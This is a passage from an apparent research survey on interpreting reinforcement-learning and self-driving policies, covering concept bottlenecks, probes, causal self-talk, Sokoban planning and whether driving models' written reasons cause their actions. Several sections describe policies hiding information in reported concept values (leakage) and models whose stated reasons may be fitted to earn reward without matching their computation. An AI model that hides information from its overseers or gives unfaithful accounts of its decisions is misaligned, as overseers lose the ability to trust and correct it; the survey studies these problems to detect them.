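where c_j is the true value of concept j and ĉ_j is the estimate. The error L_j is the squared difference for a quantity such as the gap, and the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no concept such as a green light. This is the usual sum of a reward loss and an auxiliary loss. Accurate concepts earn no reward, so the agent has no incentive to seek out situations that are easy to describe.

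### Correcting a concept while the policy runs

Suppose low sun makes the car's network report a green light when the light is red. A safety driver or a second sensor can set the concept to "red". Without any retraining, the second part of the network then recomputes the action from the corrected list, and the car waits.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tested such corrections in a game of tag between two teams of small robots. The defenders must keep the attackers away from a goal and can remove them by tagging them. The defenders' concepts are whether an attacker is within tagging range, which attacker to pursue, which strategy the attacking team is following, and the direction and distance of each attacker.

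The concepts affected behaviour in the way their names suggest. When the researchers forced the range concept to "yes", the defenders became much more likely to try to tag. When they forced the strategy concept to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side.

The researchers then had a program replace every wrong concept with its true value at every time step. They compared a policy that acts only on concepts with one that also has a side channel of unlabelled numbers, and with an ordinary policy without concepts. These are the defenders' win rates with two robots on each team:

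| Policy | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 83% | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| Concepts and side channel | 51% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | – | 35% | – |

In simulation, the policy's concept estimates needed little correction. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the typical error in an attacker's estimated direction rose from about 18 to 107 degrees. Correcting the concepts raised the concept-only policy from 5 wins in 20 games to 19. This comparison, which isn't possible with an ordinary policy, shows that the second part of the network had learned a strategy that still worked and that nearly all the losses came from misjudged concepts.

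The program took the true values from a motion-capture system, and no person could supply so many corrections so quickly. Partial corrections were less reliable. Correcting only the directions and distances gave 16 wins in 20. Correcting the range and target as well gave 12 wins, even though the policy had more accurate information. The four-game difference could be chance. It could also be because the policy had learned from concept estimates that were consistent with one another, while a mixture of corrected and uncorrected values may describe a situation that never occurred in training.

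Grupen also overwrote concepts, but to find out whether agents cooperate. In a simulated kitchen, two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. When Grupen replaced each agent's estimates about its teammate with fixed values, one team's reward collapsed, while another team lost nothing because its members worked separately. Grupen then replaced the cooperating team's estimates one at a time. Only the teammate's orientation mattered, which is surprising because cooks would normally also need to know where their partner is and what it is carrying.

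### A Pong agent that ignored the ball

Video games and traffic both depend on relations between objects, such as the distance between two cars. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) therefore introduces SCoBots, agents with two bottlenecks in a row. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away in a given direction.

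In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, the tree exposed a fault that researchers had not noticed. The agent based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated at above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than chance.

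Ordinary deep agents failed in the same way, although their heatmaps had looked sensible, highlighting both paddles and the ball. The bottleneck also made the fault easy to fix. Agents trained without the opponent on their list of objects played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as deep agents or better. SCoBots had some advantage, because people had removed concepts they considered unimportant and had added rewards in some games. In the skiing game, SCoBots without this help did worse than random play, as did the deep agents. SCoBots also received almost perfect object positions from the game's memory. When the researchers hid 5 per cent of objects and added noise to the positions, versions that kept the neural network learned about equally well in all but one game.

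### How a concept can carry hidden information

A correct concept can still mislead if its exact value carries extra information. Suppose the car's list includes "the light is green" but nothing about cyclists. During training, the network could learn to report a green light as 0.99 when the road is clear and 0.95 when a cyclist is crossing. The second part of the network could then learn to wait whenever the value is below 0.97.

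The concept loss does little to prevent this. Outputting 0.95 instead of 0.99 raises the cross-entropy by 0.04, or the total loss by 0.004 if λ is 0.1, while hitting a cyclist reduces the reward by far more. A passenger would see a green light reported correctly in both cases and not know why the car sometimes waits. Worse, an engineer who "corrected" the value from 0.95 to 1 would make the car drive at the cyclist.

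Researchers call this leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts omits something the task requires. One remedy is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1 before the policy chooses an action. The network could then convey the cyclist's presence only by falsely reporting a red light, an error that people can see.

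Rounding can lower accuracy, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found for image classifiers. Models with strictly binary concepts leaked little information and became accurate once people had corrected most of their concepts. But they started at much lower accuracy and improved slowly over the first few corrections.

Grupen tested for leakage in a game about cleaning up pollution by replacing all of the agents' estimates with the true values. If the policies depended heavily on signals hidden in the estimates, their reward should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly. Even a slight fall suggests some leakage, because using the true values also removes ordinary estimation errors, which should have raised the reward.

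Leakage might also explain the odd result in the kitchen, since the estimate of a teammate's orientation may have carried other information about the teammate. When Grupen trained new agents without the orientation concept, they came to depend just as heavily on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen interprets both results as brittle habits of coordination, which is equally possible. Repeating the true-value test in the kitchen would help decide between the two explanations.

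### A side channel around the bottleneck

Designers who can't list every relevant concept often add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the second part of the network receives alongside the concepts. A self-driving car could then react to cyclists even if the designers hadn't included them as a concept. But the car's actions would no longer depend only on information that people can interpret.

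Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep concept information out of the side channel by making its values uncorrelated with the concepts. This is a weak safeguard, because uncorrelated values can still be related. If x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, x² has no correlation with x, but you can tell from x² whether x is zero. They also had to stop the procedure early to keep training stable, so it removed only part of the correlation.

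The side-channel policy won 2 of its 20 games with real robots, and none after correction. The side channel may not be the only cause of these losses, since this policy had been trained on only three of the five kinds of concept. Nobody could correct its information about directions and distances, and correcting that information had helped the other policy most.

A side channel can also make a correct value harmful. Suppose the network always underestimates gaps by one second at night, and the side channel indicates whether it is dark. The second part of the network learns to add a second at night. If a passenger corrects a reported gap from 3 to 4 seconds, the network still adds one and acts as though the gap were 5 seconds, so the car may turn when it should wait.

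Verghese and colleagues proved that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model almost meets two conditions that earlier work proposed as safeguards. The conditions concern where the model stores information and don't restrict how its second part reacts to a changed concept.

They then measured the problem in a network that uses 50 concepts and a side channel to identify 200 bird species from photographs. They applied an earlier remedy, which trains the network to do well once all its concepts are correct. Correcting all 50 then helped on average. But when the researchers corrected the concepts one by one in random order, in 91.2 per cent of the orders the average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

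Their own remedy adds a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error:

L_mono = average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent, while the network's accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. That share counts even tiny increases. The average size of the worst increase fell much more, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The method might also work for policies, but a corrected action changes what the agent observes next, and a loss that scores one image at a time can't measure those later effects.

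### Does the bottleneck lower performance?

Grupen's agents earned as much reward as ordinary agents when λ, the weight on the concept loss, was 0.5 or less. Their reward fell when λ was above 0.75. At 5 or more, the concept loss dominated training, so reward dropped to zero in all but the easiest setting. The agents still learned to describe their surroundings, but not how to act.

The choice of concepts matters at least as much. In simulation, the concept-only policy for tag won 83 per cent of its games, but only 23 per cent when Zabounidis and colleagues trained it without directions and distances among its concepts. The full concept-only policy had a large lead over the ordinary policy partly because the ordinary policy had learned little more than to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag.

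Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose a short list from many candidates. They consider a concept relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions. For any two states s and s′, they compute

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where the maximum runs over the actions. Imagine two scenes at the junction that differ only in a crossing cyclist. If going is worth 8.9 without the cyclist and −100 with one, D is at least 108.9. A policy whose concepts are the same in both scenes has to treat them alike, so the list needs a concept that separates them. The colour of the oncoming car separates only scenes with equal Q-values and can be left out. The algorithm searches for the list of a given length that leaves the least total difference between states it can't tell apart.

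Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a policy loses by using the list. If ε is the largest remaining difference between two confused states, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 this is 20,000 · ε, which is too loose to be reassuring in practice. The method also requires Q-value estimates, which the researchers get from an ordinary policy they have already trained.

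The experiments show that having too few concepts, or estimating them inaccurately, limits a policy. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, where scores run from 0 to 100, policies with two concepts scored at most 38. With three concepts that the network estimated correctly 95 per cent of the time, the score was 77, but at 85 per cent accuracy no policy scored above 43, however many concepts it had. An accuracy of 95 per cent was enough for a score of 93 in MiniGrid, where an agent has to find a key and open a door, but not for near-optimal play in Pong.

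Raman and colleagues also tested whether well-chosen concepts make corrections more useful. They cut training short, so that the policies and their concept estimates had room to improve, and then corrected a random half of the concepts. Afterwards, policies with concepts chosen by the algorithm earned more reward than those with concepts chosen by the best alternative method, by 40 per cent in CartPole, 87 per cent in MiniGrid, 4 per cent in Pong and 0.5 per cent in Boxing. These figures don't measure how much the corrections helped, because the algorithm's policies were already ahead before any correction.

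### The cost of labels

Training a policy to use named concepts requires examples in which the concepts' values are known. In most of these experiments, the labels came from a simulator or a game's memory, so no one had to label examples by hand. For the robots' policies, a program supplied the true concept values throughout 10 million time steps of training. A person labeling one step per second would need about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 eight-hour days, to do the same. Some concepts, such as a real driver's intention to yield, may be impossible to label with certainty.

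Designers can save work by labelling only basic properties and calculating the rest. SCoBots need to recognise objects, but fixed formulas then give every distance and speed without further labels. Object detectors that learn without labels could reduce the work further, although Delfosse and colleagues report that agents perform worse with them.

Choosing fewer concepts also helps. For the bird photographs, researchers usually use 112 of 312 concepts, chosen by hand. The selection method of Raman and colleagues came within 0.6 per cent of that performance with only 80. But the method needs the values of all the candidate concepts in a sample of cases before it can choose, so it reduces labelling only later, when the network learns to estimate the chosen concepts. Raman and colleagues also mention LICORICE, a method by Ye and colleagues for training concept policies with few labels. Other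 researchers use language and vision models to propose the concepts.

### Concepts that nobody defined

Letting the network find its own concepts is the most radical way to save human effort. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) did this for Go on a 7×7 board. Pravetz trained an ordinary agent, froze its encoder and used k-means to sort the encoder's outputs into 64 groups. A new policy then learned to choose a move from the group number alone. It won 99.1 per cent of its games against a standard Go program, about as many as the original agent.

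To test whether the groups influence the moves, Pravetz replaced the group number in each of 500 positions with each of five alternatives. The move changed in 69.4 per cent of these 2,500 cases. The policy receives only the group number, so the number was bound to determine the move. The test therefore measures only how often two groups lead to different moves, and in about three cases out of ten they led to the same one.

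The test also doesn't show what any group means. When Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random starting points, the groupings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Winning doesn't require meaningful groups. One variant that produced the same action in every position still beat the Go program in 97.2 per cent of games. In Breakout, where small differences in the ball's position matter, the same method played no better than a random agent.

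Switching off individual groups was more informative. Pravetz replaced the moves for one group at a time with random legal moves. The win rate fell from 100 to 90.6 per cent for the most common group, which covered 33 per cent of positions, and to 51.8 per cent for another group, which covered only 15.4 per cent. A group's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance, but an engineer would still have to study the positions in the second group to learn why that group matters.

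Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, tried to name concepts after their agents had learned them. The agents fight as a team in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each has 16 concept slots, which learn without labels to support good decisions and to reconstruct the agent's observations. The researchers then measure which part of the observation each slot helps most to reconstruct and name the slot after that part, for example "enemy 3" or "own state".

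In a battle between three agents and five enemies, the team won all of its games. When Sun and colleagues fixed either the slot for enemy 3 or the slot for the agent's own state at "absent", the team won none. It still won 90 per cent when they did the same to the slot for either teammate. These results come from one trained model, with ten games for each setting, but a fall from ten wins to none is too large to be chance.

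The slots' effects on the win rate are more certain than the accuracy of their names. All five enemies are units of the same type, yet fixing their slots at "absent" gave win rates from 0 to 70 per cent. The team may concentrate on particular enemies, or the slots may contain more information than their names suggest. In a recorded game, one slot behaved as its name implies. Its activity weakened when enemy 1 was far away and dropped when that enemy died. However, the naming procedure gives every part of the observation its own slot, even where the match is poor.

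A slot named after one enemy could also carry almost anything the agent remembers, besides information about that enemy. Each slot contains 16 numbers computed from the agent's whole memory state, and the "absent" setting changes how the slot combines them without removing them. Together the slots hold 256 numbers, four times as many as the memory state.

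## Does a reported belief show what the policy acted on?

A concept bottleneck guarantees that the reported values affect the action, even if they carry more information than their names suggest. Most auxiliary outputs lack that guarantee. A side readout shows only that the memory state contains certain information, not that the policy uses it. A self-driving car could display "oncoming driver yields: 0.97" but turn only because it has learned to go whenever the light has been green for two seconds.

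### Information that a network contains but does not use

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, that selected targets unreliably when given written instructions naming the target object. Probes trained on the policies' activations nevertheless identified the correct target almost perfectly. The failures therefore can't be due to the networks losing the target's identity altogether; it was encoded but did not reliably control which object the robot selected. The probes' accuracy is less surprising given that they read the activations at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name.

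An inaccurate readout doesn't prove that the policy lacks the information or doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count well from the same positions, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer.

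Accurate readouts often go along with good performance. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tested a robot model on 515 instructions in 256 simulated scenes, and the model tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could read more accurately. The paper notes that this doesn't show causation. For example, an object that stands out from its surroundings may be easier both to decode and to grasp.

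### Why feeding the report back is not enough

The obvious remedy is to turn the side readout into a routed output. If z_t is the report at time t, the agent receives it together with the next observation, and the update of the memory state becomes

m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t).

The report is redundant, since f also receives the memory state m_t, and it may be less reliable than m_t. Roy and colleagues feed back a message drawn at random from the reported probabilities. If the memory state implies a 97 per cent chance that the driver will yield, the message will still be "won't yield" 3 per cent of the time. Training for reward then favours a network that relies on its memory state and ignores the message.

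### Five requirements for an explanation

Roy and colleagues want an explanation method to meet five requirements. It should be grounded, so that people can understand what its output means, and flexible enough to produce different forms, such as categories, graphs or sentences. It should interfere as little as possible with the system's training and performance, and scale to networks of any size. It should also be faithful, ideally enough that someone can check the explanation by intervening on it.

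Roy and colleagues judge that the common methods all fail at least one of these requirements. Heatmaps are inflexible because they can only describe the input. Concept bottlenecks and similar designs restrict how the policy works. Analyzing a trained network by hand may reveal what it computes, but it takes many hours and often explains only a handful of neurons. Side readouts meet every requirement except faithfulness, so the researchers started with one and tried to make it faithful.

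### Giving the message to an earlier memory state

They think of the report as a message that the agent sends to itself. Their method, causal self-talk, gives the sender and the receiver different information by making the receiver an earlier version of the agent. During training, the algorithm replaces the current memory state with one from an earlier time t′, but keeps the current message and the next observation:

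m′_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_{t′}).

Suppose the oncoming driver in the left-turn example began to brake two seconds ago. The algorithm restores the car's memory state from three seconds ago, which contains no sign of braking, and adds the current message, "yields: 0.97". The next observation shows the oncoming car's position and speed, but not that it has been slowing down. The message is now the best evidence of the driver's intention, so the network can earn more reward by learning to use it.

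A single recorded episode provides many such exercises, because any message can be paired with any earlier memory state. An episode of 100 steps has 4,950 such pairs.

The algorithm also needs a standard for what the agent should do with the message, and Roy and colleagues tried three. In the reward variant, the agent keeps acting in its environment with the restored memory state and learns from the rewards that follow. This requires additional experience, whereas the other two can learn from recordings.

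The memory-reconstruction variant trains the agent to recover the memory state it would have had without the swap. Its loss is the squared distance between the two:

L_MR = ‖m′_{t+1} − m_{t+1}‖².

The policy-distillation variant compares actions instead of memory states. Its loss is the KL divergence between the agent's normal policy and its policy after the swap, summed over the following steps. If the car would normally go with probability 0.9 but goes with probability 0.6 after the swap, that step contributes 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The loss is zero when the message fully restores the normal behaviour, even if the memory states still differ.

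### Looking for ducks

Roy and colleagues tested the three variants in DaxDucks, a task in a simulated building with a middle room and a duck in each of four outer rooms. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four made-up tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts in the middle room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earns a reward if it runs into the right duck. It can read a duck's tag only by entering the duck's room and looking straight at it.

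After each attempt, the agent returns to the middle room and receives a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their tags, but one time in ten the tags are shuffled. An agent that remembers the tags can go straight to the right room, while one that doesn't know them has to visit 2.5 rooms on average.

The agents reported their beliefs in one of two forms. The one-hot message names a room for each of the four tags. The language message is a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." In both cases, training compared the message with the ducks' true locations.

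The researchers measured correlational faithfulness by checking, when the agent was in the middle room, how strongly its report favoured the room it visited next. They measured causal faithfulness by inserting a message stating that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen room and recording how often the agent went there. An agent that ignores the message would enter that room first a quarter of the time by chance.

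With one-hot messages, all the methods, including the ordinary side readout, had similar correlational faithfulness but very different causal faithfulness. The side readout necessarily had no causal faithfulness. Feeding the report back raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance, while all three variants of causal self-talk raised it substantially. The comparison is fairly solid, since Roy and colleagues averaged over 5 to 10 training runs for each method. It also shows that the correlational measure hardly distinguishes a report that guides the agent from one that can't.

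The results with sentences were weaker. The reward variant worked best and policy distillation worked moderately well, but memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make the messages causally faithful. One likely reason is that a sentence about one duck can't convey the values of all 512 units in the agent's memory layer.

The researchers also used the messages to steer the agent. They shuffled the tags before every attempt, so that the agent's own knowledge was of little use, and inserted messages with the ducks' true locations. The agent could use these messages to collect more reward, so people could guide it in the same terms it used to report its beliefs. This worked best with the reward variant.

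### What resetting the memory leaves open

In all these experiments, t′ was zero, so the algorithm always restored the memory state from the start of the episode. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the message therefore has to contain everything that matters for the agent's behaviour, which is feasible with four ducks but unrealistic in traffic. They also acknowledge that, as a result, they had to reset the agent's memory to change a message effectively.

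The second consequence weakens the result on causal faithfulness. When an agent's memory has just been reset to its starting state, it contains no information about where the ducks are, so the agent has good reason to follow the message. The experiment doesn't show that an agent with an intact memory would follow a message that contradicts that memory. Testing this would be equivalent to overwriting the car's reported 0.99 with 0.90 and changing nothing else. Restoring more recent memory states during training would help, because the agent would have to combine the message with the information still in its memory, but Roy and colleagues left this general version for future work.

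They also suspect that the reward variant did so well because accurate messages about a duck's location earn reward in this task. In other tasks, the most useful message may not be the most accurate one. For instance, if a car with a restored memory state tends to turn too boldly, a message that understates the chance of yielding could prevent crashes. It is also unknown how the method performs with few labels or in situations the messages were not trained on. The messages describe only the agent's beliefs about the world, while a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also include its goals and plans.

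### Reading policies that were never trained to report

Causal self-talk has to be part of an agent's training. For an existing policy, researchers can train probes on its activations instead. The most common kind is the linear probe, which computes a score for each possible answer k as a weighted sum of the activations g,

score_k = w_k · g,

and chooses the answer with the highest score. A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself from whatever information it finds. Even a linear probe may owe its success to the observations rather than to anything the policy has learned, so researchers often train a second probe on the raw observations for comparison.

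*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* applied this method to a policy that imitates recorded drivers, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and a model that predicts traffic. The probes divided the surroundings into 64 squares and predicted which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

The policies' own plans were much easier to read than their predictions about others. For the imitation policy, the probe's F1 score was above 50 per cent for the ego vehicle's future position but below 10 per cent for other vehicles. The reinforcement learning policy produced a more surprising result as its training grew from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes:

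| | 1,000 scenes | 10,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached its goal | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Probe's advantage over raw observations, 1 second ahead | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Probe's advantage over raw observations, 4 seconds ahead | 0.068 | −0.008 |

The last two rows give differences in F1 score for the positions of other vehicles. The policy became much better at driving, while the probe lost its entire advantage for predictions four seconds ahead. The policy may have learned to do without long predictions, or may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Better policies might also make traffic easier to predict from the raw observations. Good driving doesn't guarantee that the network contains a readable forecast of other vehicles.

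In collisions, both policies showed a clear rise in the probe's signal for the area close to the car only in the last second before impact. This suggests that the policies detected the danger too late to avoid the crash, but collisions are a selective sample. When a policy detects a danger early, it usually avoids the crash, so the case never enters the analysis. Comparing collisions with near misses would show whether earlier signals help the policies avoid crashes.

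Another test removed all other vehicles from the scene. This should have made driving easier, but both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. They had apparently come to depend on traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it, though training on more scenes reduced the effect.

### Changing a prediction inside the network

To find out whether the predictions affect the plan, the researchers altered them. A linear probe has a list of weights for each square, and adding one square's weights to a vehicle's activations makes the network represent the vehicle as heading for that square. In some scenes the researchers moved another vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The ego vehicle's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy and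 40 of 64 for the traffic model.

The imitation policy often slowed down or changed its route when another vehicle was in the way, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have. An average over all cases would have hidden this difference.

These results are evidence that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, but the plan was the output of a second probe. The researchers didn't measure whether the car drove differently, and a policy doesn't necessarily follow a plan that a probe can decode.

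Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, measured how internal concepts affect the choices of driving models that score many candidate paths and pick the best. They found the concepts with a sparse autoencoder rather than with probes trained on labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each number often corresponds to a recognisable concept. When the researchers switched off concepts associated with errors, the models chose paths with fewer collisions and better compliance with traffic lights, without retraining. The concepts clearly influence the choice of path, but their names are less certain because they depend partly on people looking at the scenes in which each concept is most active.

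### Finding and changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combines probes and interventions most thoroughly. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent plays well although nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

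Two probes tested whether the agent plans square by square. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". The agent's memory state has 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and a probe given only these 32 numbers did far better than one given the raw square. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

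The routes also developed as plans should. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent abandoned routes that proved blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded routes became more accurate. In one set of puzzles, pushing the nearest box onto its target would seal off a corridor with another box at its end. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the agent needed no extra steps before moving when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14.

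All this is still correlational. For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally it chose the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size. The percentages show how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

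| Layer changed | Walking, probe weights | Walking, random weights | Pushing, probe weights | Pushing, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better than the random ones, and the decoded plan usually changed along with the behaviour. But random weights also succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six comparisons, and their results varied greatly between sets. Disturbing a network can produce the expected behaviour without changing the intended belief. The driving study's success rates of just over 60 per cent would therefore be stronger evidence with the same kind of control. The study illustrates the effect of random predictions in several scenes but reports no success rate for them.

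In the Sokoban experiment, the agent never steps onto a wall, so the weights for "never" may partly represent "this square is a wall". The intervention could then have changed what the agent perceived rather than what it planned. Perception and planning may not be separate inside such a network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly reverse-engineers a Sokoban network and shows that particular parts of its memory state store the future moves of boxes. Obstacles produce negative values in the same parts. These values spread backwards along a planned route and erase its last steps, so that another route can emerge.

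Their analysis goes further than a probe because it also explains how the network extends and corrects its plans, though Sokoban suits this kind of study unusually well, since each square of the board has its own place in the memory state. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether such agents learn to plan in general.

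### Tests for an auxiliary output

A developer who wants to know how far to trust an output such as "oncoming driver yields: 0.97" can run the following tests:

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with the truth in new scenes | The output is mostly wrong | The policy ignores it |
| Compare it with a probe trained on raw observations | The information was just as easy to read from the observations | The policy ignores it |
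| Change the relevant part of the scene and check that the output follows | The output depends on a coincidence in the training data | The policy ignores it |
| Compare the output with the policy's actions | The policy regularly acts against its report | Something else causes both |
| Remove the information and see whether behaviour changes | The policy never needed anything that was removed | The removal damaged something else |
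| Overwrite the output with another meaningful value | The output has no influence on the action | A hidden estimate also influences it |
| Keep the output fixed and change the evidence behind it | A hidden estimate bypasses the output in the tested scenes | It does so in other scenes |

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) draws similar distinctions for robot policies. It separates weak decodability, where a probe works on data like its training data, from strong decodability, where the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the input. Neither shows that the policy uses the signal for its decisions, which the paper calls steerability. In the left-turn example, a researcher would test strong decodability by making the oncoming car accelerate instead of brake, keeping the rest of the scene the same, and checking that the reported chance of yielding falls.

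Removal tests are easy to misread. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises two conditions from earlier research: a removal should be complete, leaving no other copy of the information, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. If the car drives normally after a removal, it may be using a second copy. If it drives badly, the removal may also have destroyed its estimate of the gap. Researchers can check how much damage any removal of that size would do by removing the same amount of randomly chosen information, as in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026).

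The same study shows that the choice of measure matters. When the researchers switched off either of a puzzle-solving model's two memory streams, the share of individual symbols it got right hardly changed, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 or 8.5 per cent, depending on the stream. A single wrong step can make a path useless. Similarly, a car's average steering error could stay almost the same while it makes more dangerous turns.

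Overwriting an output has a weakness too, because the new value may contradict everything else the policy observes. If the oncoming car has almost stopped, a report that it won't yield describes a situation that never occurred in training, so the policy's response may reveal little about how it normally uses the report. A better test uses scenes where both values are plausible and a small change should reverse the decision. In the left-turn example, waiting is worth 6, while going is worth 6.7 when the chance of yielding is 97 per cent and 4.5 when it is 95 per cent. If the policy acts on its report, lowering the reported chance from 97 to 95 per cent should make the car wait.

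## Do written reasons explain the actions that follow them?

A display such as "oncoming driver yields: 0.97" leaves a passenger to work out what the car will do. A sentence can give both the action and its cause, as in "Wait, because the oncoming car is not slowing down". Many recent driving systems write such sentences before they plan a path. These systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and produce actions. A VLA can mention anything in the scene, whereas Roy and colleagues' agent could write only about the location of a duck. Both can be tested the same way, by changing the sentence and checking whether the action changes to match.

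### How the Alpamayo models write a reason and plan a path

Researchers have run this test mostly on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights are public. The design comes from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model that can process images receives the camera views and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A second network, the action expert, then plans about six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of numbers, one for acceleration and one for how sharply the car turns. It starts from random numbers and moves them towards a plan in ten steps:

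a ← a + 0.1 · v(a, o, reason).

Here a is the unfinished plan, o is the images and the car's motion, and v is the direction the action expert computes. In training, the correct direction is a human driver's plan minus the random numbers. If a random number is 1 and the driver's acceleration was −2, the direction is −3, and ten steps of 0.1 × (−3) lead from 1 to −2.

The reason is a routed output because v depends on the images as well as the reason. The action expert can plan to brake for a pedestrian even if the text doesn't mention one.

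The model learns to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. Large language models generated most of the labels, and people wrote the rest. Annotators picked out possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then watched what the driver did, so that they wouldn't cite events that had not happened yet. Each label is still an outsider's account of why a human driver braked or turned. Imitating these labels teaches the model to write sensible explanations, but doesn't require those explanations to match the model's own computation.

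Training with reasons improved the planning. On difficult scenes, the average error of the best of six planned paths was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone. Part of this gain may come from better internal features, as it did when Mirowski and colleagues' maze agents learned to predict depth.

Reinforcement learning follows the supervised training. The model produces several reasons and paths for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The reward has three parts. First, another AI model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the reference label. Second, fixed rules give 1 point if the path performs the manoeuvre that the reason describes, and 0 if it doesn't. The third part scores the path for closeness to the human driver's path, collisions and comfort.

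*Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage improved reasoning grades by 45 per cent and agreement between the reasoning and the path by 37 per cent. However, a model can get the point for agreement either by fitting the path to the text or by fitting the text to a path it would have planned anyway.

The current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and was also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA reports a reasoning score of 0.433 and a simulated driving score of 1.50, compared with 0.414 and 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The company presents the written reasons as insight into why the model made a decision, but these benchmarks score the text and the driving separately. NVIDIA (2026) has also released AlpaGym, which uses reinforcement learning to train driving models on the consequences of their decisions in simulation.

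### Editing the reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the driving path depends on the written reason in four models. Two are Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The third, AutoVLA, produces its path as a continuation of its text. The fourth, ORION, answers questions about the scene and the right manoeuvre, but its planner receives an embedding, a list of numbers from inside the language model, rather than the text of the answers. The embedding may contain more or less information than the written answers.

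The researchers used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 real driving events from PhysicalAI-AV. In each scene they let the model write its reason, edited it, and had the model plan again from the same images and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
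- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, such as right instead of left.
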